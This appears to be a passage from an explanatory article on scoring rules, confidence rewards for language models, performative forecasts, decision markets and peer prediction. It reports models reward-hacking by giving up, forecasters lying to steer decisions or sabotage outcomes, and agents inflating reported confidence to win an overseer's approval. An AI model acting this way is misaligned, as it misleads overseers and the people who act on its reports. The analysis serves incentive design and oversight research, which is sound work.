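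However, the break-even point is a poor predictor of how much damage a hackable reward will do. Under the Brier reward with k = 2, giving up earns more on average than attempting a problem when the chance of being right is below 50%. On the hard BigMath problems, the model trained on correctness alone was right only 32% of the time, yet the model trained with the Brier reward was right just as often. On DeepMath, the model trained on correctness alone got 53% of the easy problems right, so many of them should have been worth attempting, but the model trained with the same Brier reward got none right.

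Starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right on 25% of BigMath problems, where the k = 2 reward did no harm, and on 28% of the reduced HotpotQA questions, where it did a lot of harm. Training can reinforce only what the model produces, so an incentive to give up may have no effect if the model rarely tries a worthless answer with low confidence. Once giving up has become a habit, the model can stop producing the serious attempts that would have earned more. This is a plausible explanation of both results, but Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

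The experiments with the log reward leave the same uncertainty. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from a five-way lottery and has to predict the next one. It may also answer −1, which is never right, with confidence 0. With the Brier reward at k = 1, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws. With the log reward, it answered −1 almost every time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log reward reached 59.5% accuracy, only a few points below the other models. They found no sign of hacking there and suggest that whether hacking occurs depends on the data and the size of the model.

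Their HotpotQA test contained only questions with all the relevant information, so it would have missed a model that gave up only on harder questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model fell to 20% even on questions of this kind. Model size may well matter, since the log reward with k = 1 caused a much smaller loss when Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the reduced questions, lowering accuracy from 43.7% to 33.3%.

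A k above 1 could suit designers who would rather have "Unknown" than a guess, but the reward treats "Unknown" and "Atlantis" alike, since both are wrong answers with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention directly, giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Accuracy held up at 62.1%, but the calibration error was 0.31, ten times that of the combined reward. With this kind of reward, the model learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

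### How honest is the confidence?

Even with non-hackable rewards, the designer can choose which misstatements to penalize more. Tan and colleagues constructed rewards that, unlike the Brier score, penalize overstatement more than understatement, or the reverse. Under all of them, the best strategy is to report the exact chance of being correct, so a perfect model would behave identically under each, but their trained models behaved differently. On BigMath, training on correctness alone left the 3-billion-parameter model overstating its chances by 32 percentage points on average. With the Brier reward at k = 1 it overstated them by 2 points, and with one of the rewards that penalize overstatement more, it understated them by 4.

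Large errors in confidence can cancel out and leave a good average. Under the Brier reward with k = 1, the model got 95% of the easy BigMath problems right with an average confidence of 86%, and 31% of the hard ones right with an average confidence of 50%. A proper score like this one rewards the model for honestly reporting its confidence based on the information it has, but the model evidently couldn't tell very well how hard a problem was. The remaining errors therefore need not come from how the terms were added.

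### Why a safe weight can still cost accuracy

*The Confidence Dichotomy* reports worse results for k = 1. It covers three models trained to answer questions with a search tool, each tested on three sets of questions. In eight of the nine combinations, the model trained with k = 1 was less accurate than the one trained without a confidence reward. The largest loss was on Natural Questions, where Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The k = 1 model was very well calibrated there, with an error of 0.09. With k = 1/3, accuracy was 44.5% but the calibration error was 0.31.

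The paper calls the losses at k = 1 reward hacking, even though, by the theorem, an honest attempt gets more reward than an answer sure to be wrong. Its explanation is that right and wrong answers get the same reward at confidence 0, which makes learning sensitive to question difficulty.

The formula supports a more specific version of this. The theorem compares a sure error with an attempt whose stated confidence is honest. At k = 1, an attempt with chance p of being right and stated confidence c has an expected reward of 2pc − c², which is negative when c is more than twice p. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore does better by giving up than by trying with any confidence above 0.2. At k = 1/3, the same model does better by trying as long as its confidence is below about 0.56.

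Language models usually begin training far too confident. In the paper's pilot study, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model stated an average confidence of about 0.9 on search questions it got wrong. Under the k = 1 reward, such a model can improve its score on a difficult question by lowering its confidence or by giving up, and training may reinforce either. Even if its confidence is honest, the model gains little at k = 1 by trying such a question. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns an average reward of 0.01, compared with 0.07 at k = 1/3 and 0.1 under the correctness reward alone.

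One of Tan and colleagues' non-hackable rewards, the "Brier-log hybrid", fits this explanation. It gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. For small p, the expected reward for an honest attempt is about p²/2, half as much as under the Brier reward with k = 1. On DeepMath, accuracy was 26% with the hybrid, compared with 41% with the Brier reward and 42% with the reward for correctness alone. On the other datasets, accuracy with the hybrid was nearly as high as with the other rewards.

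The training algorithm may also have affected the search results. *The Confidence Dichotomy* used GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. That division can make a proper score improper, and both Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues removed it. It's unclear from the evidence how much of the loss came from the algorithm and how much from the small incentive to try. Either way, the theorem's upper limit for k is 1, and a designer who cares about accuracy on hard questions has good reason to stay well below it.

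### Does a wider margin help?

*The Confidence Dichotomy*, published in January 2026, proposes a new reward to keep right and wrong answers further apart. Its "margin-separated calibration reward" pays

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) for a right answer and −β₂c² for a wrong one,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. By the envelope argument, the value of an answer therefore rises by at least 1 per unit of p once the model has chosen its best confidence. This holds for any positive constants, so giving up never pays more than a serious attempt with the best confidence.

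The confidence itself is a different matter. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward changes with c at the rate 2pβ₁(1 − c) − 2(1 − p)β₂c. Setting this to zero gives the most profitable confidence,

c = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂).

This equals p for every p only if β₁ = β₂. A model with a 50% chance of being right does best to claim 67% if β₁ is twice β₂, and 33% if β₁ is half of β₂. The paper requires only that both constants be positive, which isn't enough to make the reward proper.

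If both constants equal β, the reward is proper but not really new. Dividing every reward by 1 + β doesn't change what is optimal. A right answer then earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one −kc², with k = β/(1 + β). This is the ordinary Brier reward with a weight below 1. At β = 0.5, it is the k = 1/3 reward that the paper tests as a separate method.

The margin-separated reward nevertheless did better than the k = 1/3 reward on both accuracy and calibration error in all nine combinations of model and question set. Most of the differences were small. On Natural Questions, for example, Qwen2.5-3B reached 45.5% accuracy instead of 44.5%, with a calibration error of 0.303 instead of 0.307. With equal constants, the improvement could come from a different effective k, from chance, or from the larger rewards, which make the fixed penalty for bad formatting matter less. With unequal constants, the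 reward favours misstating confidence, which can still improve measured calibration. If a model remains overconfident after training, a reward that favours understatement may bring its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

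## What if one answer changes the event on which another is scored?

An answer can affect the payment for another answer through the people who read it. Suppose a company asks a forecaster for the probability that a supplier will deliver its parts on time and the probability that a product will launch on schedule, and pays the sum of the two Brier scores. A manager reads the first forecast and orders spare parts if the probability is low. The supplier never hears about the forecast, so the delivery doesn't depend on it.

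The forecaster believes that the supplier has a 60% chance of delivering on time. If the forecaster reports 0.6, the manager does nothing, and the launch has a 50% chance of staying on schedule. If the forecaster reports 0.4, the manager orders the spare parts, and that chance rises to 80%. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected first score by 0.2² = 0.04. An honest report on the launch has an expected score of −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 without the spare parts and −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 with them, a gain of 0.09. The lie therefore raises the expected total by 0.05.

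The launch forecast is honest throughout, so a company that compared its launch forecasts with its launches would find nothing wrong, and might even welcome the spare parts. But the same payment would have rewarded sabotage. If overstating the supplier's chance by 0.2 had led the manager to cancel an existing backup, and the launch's chance had fallen from 50% to 20%, the second score would also have risen to −0.16. A forecaster who can't change p can't avoid the loss p(1 − p), but this one can reduce it by making the launch more predictable, whether that means more likely to happen or more likely to fail.

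Scoring theory usually assumes this doesn't happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites McCarthy's 1956 paper, which explicitly states that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

### Slight influence is enough

Now suppose that the launch has a 70% chance of staying on schedule if the supplier forecast is honest, and that understating the supplier's chance by d raises this to 0.7 + 0.1d. Apart from a constant, the expected total is

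−d² − (0.7 + 0.1d)(0.3 − 0.1d) = −0.21 + 0.04d − 0.99d².

This is highest at d = 0.04/1.98, or about 0.02. The forecaster gains only about 0.0004 from this small lie, but honesty is no longer optimal. If the launch had a 30% chance instead, the forecaster would do best to overstate the supplier's chance by 0.02, which would make the launch less likely.

When the launch's chance p is exactly 50%, slight influence over it gives the agent no reason to lie, because the expected score on the launch, −p(1 − p), is flat there. A misreport of d that moves this chance by s × d raises the second score by s²d² and lowers the first by d², so lying raises the total only if s is greater than 1. In the opening example, a misreport of 0.2 moved the chance by 0.3, so s was 1.5.

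Small effects add up when one answer affects many questions. If the supplier forecast influenced ten launches, each with a 70% chance that shifted by 0.1 per unit of misreport, the most profitable misreport would be about 0.22. Every launch forecast that the company adds to the sum makes the most profitable misreport larger.

### A forecast that changes its own event

The same incentive exists when a forecast affects the event it describes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No honest forecast exists for this patient, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the chance of dying to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves it at 90%. Under the Brier score,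 the best report is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care.

Even when an honest forecast exists, a forecast that isn't honest usually scores better. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a bank run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, meaning that each is the true probability once published. But under the Brier score, the system gets its best expected score by forecasting a run with certainty. The run then has a probability of 94.6%, and the expected score is −0.054, compared with −0.09 for the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%.

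They prove that for any strictly proper score, some other forecast can earn more than the honest one, even when only one forecast is honest. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. If the event has only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a designer can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired by choosing a score whose curvature is large relative to its steepness. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model with audits.

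Whether a trained model would learn to do this depends on how developers train it. A model that learns to predict past events can't raise its score by influencing them, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that several common procedures, such as repeatedly refitting a model to the latest data, lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. Hudson lists ways the incentive could still arise. For example, a model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever of several models has scored best in use. Reinforcement learning on forecasts that people have acted on would also create the incentive, since a forecast that made later outcomes easier to predict would receive more reward.

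### When the forecast chooses the action

One possible solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each action. The intensive care unit would ask for the patient's chance of dying with the extra care and without it. The honest answers, 20% and 90%, stay correct whatever the unit does with them. Boeken and colleagues show that this works whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome.

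Honest answers now exist, but the forecaster may still have a reason to lie. The unit can score only the forecast for the action it takes. If the forecaster is honest, the unit gives the care, and the expected score is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16. If the forecaster claims that the patient has a 95% chance of dying with the care, the unit withholds it, and the expected score is −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody finds out what would have happened with the care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution for a single forecaster. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no score that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that this is the action they would really prefer.

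Prediction markets add a second motive, because they pay each expert for improving on the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs truthfully, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company makes the worse investment, solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

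An earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, shows that a decision market can make honesty strictly best exactly when the decision maker leaves every action some chance of being taken. If an action has no chance, an expert's expected payment for any given forecast is the same whatever the expert believes about that action, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for experts with different beliefs about it.

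If every action does have a chance, the decision maker can divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the intensive care unit gives the care with whichever probability it chooses, say 99%, and withholds it otherwise. It divides the score by 0.99 if it gives the care and by 0.01 if it doesn't. The expected payment is

0.99 × (−0.16/0.99) + 0.01 × (−0.09/0.01) = −0.25,

which is simply the sum of the two expected scores. Other probabilities would give the same sum, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the decision.

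The unit has to withhold useful care from some patients at random, and it can reduce their number only by making the payments more extreme. If an untreated patient survives after a forecast of a 90% chance of death, the forecaster's score of −0.81 becomes −81. As the probability of an action approaches zero, the market's worst-case loss grows without limit. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. A machine learning system would also need enormous amounts of data to learn from actions it almost never takes.

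A decision maker who can put a value on the outcome can instead pay the expert for the outcome itself. Chen and colleagues show in the 2014 paper that, for many kinds of preferences, including maximising an expected value, the decision maker can give a single expert an incentive to recommend the preferred action without randomising. The expert then gives only a recommendation, but Boeken and colleagues show how to get honest forecasts as well, by adding a suitably scaled proper score to the payment for the outcome.

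In the intensive care example, the forecaster could earn 1 if the patient survives, plus the Brier score. The expected reward for an honest forecast is then 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 with the care and 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 without it, so the forecaster now wants the patient to receive the care. The algebra and the upper limit of 1 on the Brier score's weight are the same as for the trivia reward. This approach requires the designer to assign a value to each outcome, which is easy for a patient's survival but much harder for a decision with many kinds of consequences.

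### Paying for the stake

In the opening example, the second Brier score gives the forecaster a stake in the manager's decision, much as the banquet hall gives Boutilier's weather forecaster a stake in the mayor's. The mayor corrected for this by subtracting that stake from a proper score. The correction works there because the weather doesn't depend on the decision, so the mayor can score the forecast whichever decision is made.

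The mayor only needs to announce the score and promise to subtract the value of whatever decision follows, and doesn't have to explain in advance how the forecast will affect that decision. Keeping the decision rule secret without subtracting anything makes lying riskier, but a forecaster who can guess roughly where the mayor will switch from the park to the hall may still lie when the forecast is close to that point.

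The subtraction may make the forecaster's expected payment negative, and a forecaster who is free to refuse might then refuse. The mayor may have to pay as much as the difference between the forecaster's best and worst outcomes to guarantee that the forecaster takes part, whatever the mayor would otherwise have done. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose stake is small, or whose interests are close to the decision maker's. If the mayor can only estimate the stake, the forecaster may still have an incentive to lie, but that incentive is strongest when the mayor is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall, and a wrong decision then does little damage.

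The company with the two forecasts would have difficulty knowing how much to subtract, because the forecaster's stake depends on how predictable the launch is, which is what the company is asking. It can't rely on the forecaster's own answer to set the amount. Suppose the company tried to cancel the advantage of a predictable launch by adding q(1 − q) to the Brier score, where q is the launch forecast. A forecaster who believed the launch had an 80% chance would then do best to report 65%, because the company would be rewarding stated uncertainty.

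Boeken and colleagues propose paying according to an unbiased estimate of the loss from misreporting alone, which is (q − p)² for the Brier score. If the company had two similar launches with independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ and the same probability p, it could pay

−(q − y₁)(q − y₂),

which has an expected value of −(q − p)². An honest forecaster then expects zero whether p is 0.5 or 0.8. Lying about the supplier would still cost 0.04 and would gain nothing. The company needs two independent outcomes under the same conditions, however, and many events happen only once.

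### One report that earns a score and permission

In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, an overseer approves an AI agent's action if the agent reports a high enough chance of success. The agent still benefits from approval, and the overseer takes into account that this leads it to lie about that chance. Suppose the overseer breaks even on actions with a 60% chance of success, and permission is worth 0.04 to the agent, in units of its Brier score.

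If the overseer approves every report of at least 0.6, an agent with a belief of 0.4 loses 0.2² = 0.04 in expected score by claiming 0.6, which is exactly what permission is worth to it. The overseer could therefore approve actions with only a 40% chance of success. Raising the threshold to 0.8 solves this. An agent with a belief of 0.6 is now indifferent between reporting honestly and claiming 0.8. With a belief of 0.55, the agent would lose 0.0625 by claiming 0.8, which is more than permission is worth, so it reports honestly and the overseer refuses. With a belief of 0.65, it would lose only 0.0225, so it claims 0.8 and the overseer approves. The overseer approves the right actions, although every agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8.

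The overseer can't avoid these inflated reports by choosing a better approval rule. The ideal rule never approves agents with beliefs below 0.6 and always approves those above. If the chance of approval rose linearly with the report, all agents would inflate their reports by the same amount, except near the limit of 1, so the chance of approval would rise only gradually with their beliefs. If the overseer instead guaranteed approval for some report below 0.8, agents with beliefs slightly below 0.6 would gain by making that report. Every rule that sorts the agents correctly must therefore guarantee approval only for reports of at least 0.8, and agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8 have to inflate their reports to get it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove the equivalent result for every strictly proper score.

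The bar can be gradual. In this example, the chance of approval can rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at 0.8 and still sort the agents correctly, but it can't rise more gently. The height of the bar depends on which score is used, and with the log score and the same numbers it would be about 0.73. The height doesn't depend on how many agents hold each belief, which makes the bar easier to set.

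The overseer has to know how much the agent values permission relative to accuracy. If permission were really worth 0.09, agents with beliefs as low as 0.5 would claim 0.8. If it were worth only 0.01, the overseer would lose good actions, because agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7 would no longer find the claim worthwhile. If it were worth more than 0.16, no bar would deter every agent below 0.6, because an agent with a belief of 0.6 loses only 0.16 in expected score by claiming certainty. The overseer could then approve only reports of 1, and only some of the time. If permission were worth 0.32, approving half of those reports would again deter every agent below 0.6, but it would also refuse half of the good actions.

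Subtracting exactly what permission is worth from the agent's reward, as Boutilier's method does, would make the reports honest. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this wouldn't improve approval decisions if a workable approval threshold exists. It would help only if the reported number had another use. A clinician might act on it, or an analyst might average it with other forecasts, and averaging wouldn't remove an inflation they all shared. Their model covers a single report and a single decision, while real agents report on many things repeatedly.

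### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's solution keeps the decision deterministic but requires at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. In the simplest version, the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best under those forecasts.

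Suppose two honest forecasters advise the intensive care unit. The unit gives the care, and each forecaster expects to earn zero. If one instead claims that the patient has a 95% chance of dying with the care, the unit still gives it, because the other forecaster says 20%. The liar then expects to earn −(0.95 − 0.2)² = −0.56. Persuading the unit to withhold the care wouldn't have helped, because the more predictable outcome would have raised both forecasters' scores equally.

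Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, so no forecaster can gain by lying if the others are honest, and that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Forecasts for actions not taken are less reliable, since a forecaster usually loses nothing by getting them wrong. The decision maker can give forecasters a reason to be accurate about other reasonable actions by sometimes taking them, without having to risk a terrible one.

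Competition alone wouldn't solve the company's problem with the supplier. Suppose a second forecaster honestly reports 0.6 for the supplier and 0.5 for the launch, while the first reports 0.4 and 0.8. The manager orders spare parts if either supplier forecast is low, so the first forecaster's 0.4 leads to an order, which raises the launch's chance of staying on schedule from 0.5 to 0.8. The first forecaster loses to the second by 0.04 on the supplier but wins by 0.3² = 0.09 on the launch, so lying is as profitable as before. The company also has to ask for the launch's chance with and without the spare parts. Both forecasters can then answer 0.8 and 0.5, and the profit disappears.

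This assumes, as Hudson's proofs do, that the forecasters have the same information. A forecaster who knew more than its rival could still gain by steering the decision toward the action the rival was most wrong about, much as the solar expert did.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training took account of how each forecast affected the decision, which made manipulation easy to learn. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions taken but much less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept improving. A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Making two slightly different copies of a model compete removed more of this behaviour, and faster,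 than training in which the forecasts didn't influence the decision. Because the copies disagreed slightly, these results are encouraging about the shared-information assumption, but they don't test forecasters with very different knowledge.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another way to remove the influence is to score a forecast only if nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for a very capable AI system that answers questions and might use its answers to manipulate people. With a small probability, a program hides the system's answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the system with a proper score. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system receives zero reward. They call this design a counterfactual oracle, because the system's best answer is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

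The design also works for sums. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions at once, with a total reward equal to the sum of the scores if the program hides the answers and zero if it doesn't. In the company's case, the manager would sometimes decide about the spare parts without seeing either forecast. The forecasts would be scored only on those occasions, when the supplier forecast couldn't affect the launch. Condition (b) would hold again, so honest reports would be best with any positive weights. The program has to hide all the answers together, because if it hid the launch forecast but showed the manager the supplier forecast, the original incentive would return.

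The answers may be wrong about what happens once people have read them. In Hudson's example, if the intensive care unit gives no extra care by default, the oracle will forecast a 90% chance that the patient dies. That forecast is a useful warning, but the chance is 20% once the unit has acted on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for forecasts that people read.

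Hiding answers also has drawbacks. If the program hides one answer in a hundred, the system learns only from that one, and people have to manage without its advice on that occasion. They also have to be able to check the hidden answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the forecast is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model the system uses for planning, so people can read them all. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong argues that a system trained to continue a sequence could give the same kind of answer without a reward.

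When an oracle's answer is hidden, people must also avoid asking someone else. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may anticipate this and forecast a world in which they have read the second one's answer. Its forecast would then depend on the second oracle's influence, even though nobody had read the first answer.

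## What if one answer is used to grade another?

All the payments so far rely on an outcome that somebody can check, such as a delivery or a patient's survival. Some questions have no such outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) lists as examples a policy's causal effects, events in the distant future, and whether a social media post is misinformation. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) adds online courses with hundreds of thousands of students, who have to grade one another's work. In these cases, designers pay for a report according to how it compares with other people's reports, an approach called peer prediction.

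The simplest version pays two people whenever they agree. But a diner who disliked a very popular restaurant expects other diners to have liked it, so this payment rewards the diner for claiming to have liked it too. Two diners can also agree every time by calling every restaurant good, without visiting any of them.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) instead treats each report as an implied forecast of another person's report, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If liking a meal implies a 76% chance that the next diner liked theirs, a diner who reports "good" is scored as if they had forecast 76%. Honest reporting then gives the highest expected score as long as the others are honest, but the designer has to know these probabilities in advance.

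### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for an answer and for a forecast of everyone's answers. For a yes/no question in a large population, let x̄ be the share of people who answer yes and y one person's forecast of that share. Let ȳ be the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for yes, and ȳ′ the geometric mean of their forecasts for no. The payment for the answer is

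ln(x̄/ȳ) for yes, or ln((1 − x̄)/ȳ′) for no,

and the payment for the forecast is

x̄ ln(y/x̄) + (1 − x̄) ln((1 − y)/(1 − x̄)).

The forecast payment is a log score averaged over everyone's answers and shifted so that a perfect forecast earns zero. People maximise it by reporting the share they expect. The answer payment is positive if the answer is more common than people forecast.

An example using probabilities from *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows why this rewards honest answers. A restaurant has a 70% chance of being good, in which case 80% of diners enjoy their meal. Otherwise 10% do. All the diners know these figures. A diner who enjoyed the meal takes it as evidence that the restaurant is good, and forecasts that 76% of diners enjoyed theirs. A diner who didn't enjoy it forecasts 34%.

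Suppose the restaurant really is good, so x̄ is 0.8. A disappointed diner gives it a 34% chance of being good. Learning that one more person enjoyed the meal would raise that chance to 81%, about 2.4 times as high. This factor is 0.8/0.34, the true share of diners who enjoyed the meal divided by this diner's forecast of that share. By Bayes' rule, the true share of an answer divided by someone's forecast of it is always the factor by which one more such answer would multiply the probability that person gives to the truth. The answer payment is the average logarithm of these factors, which is the average amount by which the answer would improve other people's log scores for forecasting whether the restaurant is good. Because the log score is proper, diners expect to improve those forecasts most by giving their real answer.

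A diner who enjoyed the meal expects an answer payment of about 0.13 for saying so and about −0.33 for denying it, so honesty is an equilibrium. Witkowski and Parkes give 0.19 and −0.24 because they use the expected share, 76%, but the actual share must be either 80% or 10%.

### Small groups

In a large population, one person's reports barely change the averages. If a group of ten used the same formulas, each person's reports would make up a tenth of every average. A diner who answered yes could then gain by lowering their forecast, which would lower ȳ and make the yes look more surprising. Their honest forecast for the group, counting their own yes, would be 79%, but their most profitable forecast would be 76%.

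Prelec's version for finite groups removes this cross-term by leaving people's own reports out of the averages used to calculate their payments. It gives each person one payment for every other member of the group, using averages that exclude both people's reports. It also adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

But a diner can still expect a higher score for lying. In a group of three, each average includes only one person's reports. If that person enjoyed the meal, the share of yes answers is 2/3 after adding the imaginary ones, which is less than the person's forecast of 76%. If not, the share is 1/3, slightly less than the forecast of 34%. No is therefore always the surprisingly common answer. Witkowski and Parkes calculate that a diner who enjoyed the meal expects a total of −0.45 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for changing the answer to no.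 A larger group can solve this, but how large it must be depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know.

Witkowski and Parkes repair the method for any group of at least three. To pay Ann, the program uses Bob's forecast and Carol's answer. It moves Bob's forecast up if Ann answered yes and down if she answered no, and scores the result as a forecast of Carol's answer. It then scores Ann's own forecast against Carol's answer as well. If Bob forecasts b, Ann forecasts a, and c is 1 if Carol says yes and 0 if she says no, Ann's total payment is

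[1 − (b ± δ − c)²] + [1 − (a − c)²],

with a plus sign if Ann answered yes and a minus sign if she answered no. The step δ is b or 1 − b, whichever is smaller, so the adjusted forecast stays between 0 and 1. Each bracket is a Brier score plus 1.

Suppose Ann and Bob both enjoyed their meals, so Bob forecasts 76%. If Ann knew about Bob's meal, she would give Carol an 80% chance of having enjoyed hers. Ann's yes moves Bob's forecast to 100%, while a no would move it to 53%. The expected Brier score depends only on the distance from the true belief, and 100% is closer to 80%, so yes gives her the higher expected score. Honesty always does, because Bob's forecast lies between the beliefs Ann would have after a good meal and after a bad one. Averaged over what Bob might have experienced, Ann expects a score of 0.79 for an honest yes and 0.66 for a no. The log score doesn't depend only on distance,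 so the same proof wouldn't work for it.

Ann's answer appears only in the left bracket and her forecast only in the right one. Bob's and Carol's reports take the place of the event, and Ann can't influence them. Conditions (a) and (b) therefore hold, and the designer can give the two payments any positive weights. But the repaired method works only for yes/no questions, and it still assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities.

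If Carol saw Ann's report before answering, Ann might gain by misleading her. Srinivasan and colleagues address this problem in a prediction market where participants see all earlier forecasts. The market stops at random. The final forecast determines most participants' pay, while the last few receive a flat fee. Many others add their own information before the final forecast, so an early lie has little effect. The proof requires participants' information to be independent given the truth.

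### Subtracting agreement across tasks

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Even the repaired truth serum pays its maximum of 2 if everyone always says yes and forecasts 100%. Designers can prevent this if people answer several similar questions. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes the payment that Dasgupta and Ghosh devised for yes/no questions. A person earns 1 for agreeing with a peer on a shared task and loses 1 if their answer on another task matches the peer's answer on a third.

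Suppose two diners rate several restaurants, each with the probabilities above. The table shows their expected earnings if both follow the same strategy.

| Strategy | Agreement on the same restaurant | Agreement on different restaurants | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 72% | 52% | 0.21 |
| Always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Say yes if the name starts with A to M (half of them) | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

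A diner who always says yes also earns nothing when paired with an honest peer. The peer says yes to 59% of restaurants, so the diner matches the peer 59% of the time in both comparisons.

The deduction is a deliberate cross-term, since the diner's answer about one restaurant reduces the payment for agreeing about another. It protects honesty only if diners don't know which restaurant is used for the deduction. If they knew a restaurant was used only for that, they would do best to say no there, because no is the rarer answer. The designer can get the same expected payment without this cross-term. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) uses a form that compares each answer with the peer's answer to the same task and with the peer's answer to a different one. Each of the diner's answers then affects only its own payment. After a good meal, the diner expects 0.76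 − 0.59 = 0.17 for saying yes and 0.24 − 0.41 = −0.17 for saying no.

With more than two possible answers, rewarding simple agreement works if giving one answer makes a person less likely to expect each of the others from a peer. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online course platform don't have this property. They therefore reward any pair of answers that tend to occur together, which requires the designer to know which pairs those are. *Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) extends the subtraction to probability forecasts, again assuming that people's information is independent given the outcome. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) achieves a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is best whatever the others do. Zheng and colleagues note that Kong's payment can't be split into one part for each answer,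 so it depends on how a person's own answers combine.

The last row of the table shows a weakness that Shnayder and colleagues credit Gao and others with identifying in earlier work. The proofs assume that people base their answers only on the signal the designer wants, such as their enjoyment of the meal. If they can coordinate on something else, they may earn more than honest people. Gao and colleagues suggest checking a random fraction of the answers against the truth.

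### What peer comparison can't do

Zheng and colleagues prove several limits on what a designer can learn by comparing reports, one of which concerns the labels. Suppose two people each report "high" or "low", and the designer doesn't know whether honest reports match 80% of the time or 20%. If one person swaps the labels in either case, the pattern of reports is the same as if both were honest in the other case, so no payment can make honesty strictly best in both.

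Another limit is on which beliefs the designer can ask for. A designer can pay for an honest forecast of an outcome's mean if the outcome will become known, but this can be impossible if it won't. Zheng and colleagues consider two people whose information is independent given the truth, and a designer who is unsure how accurate that information is. If the unknown quantity has at least three possible values, no scheme that pays for each task's report separately can make reporting the mean honestly strictly best. The designer has to ask for the whole probability distribution, and even that fails if the other person's information is too coarse. For example, someone who observes only yes or no can't provide enough information to check a distribution over three values.

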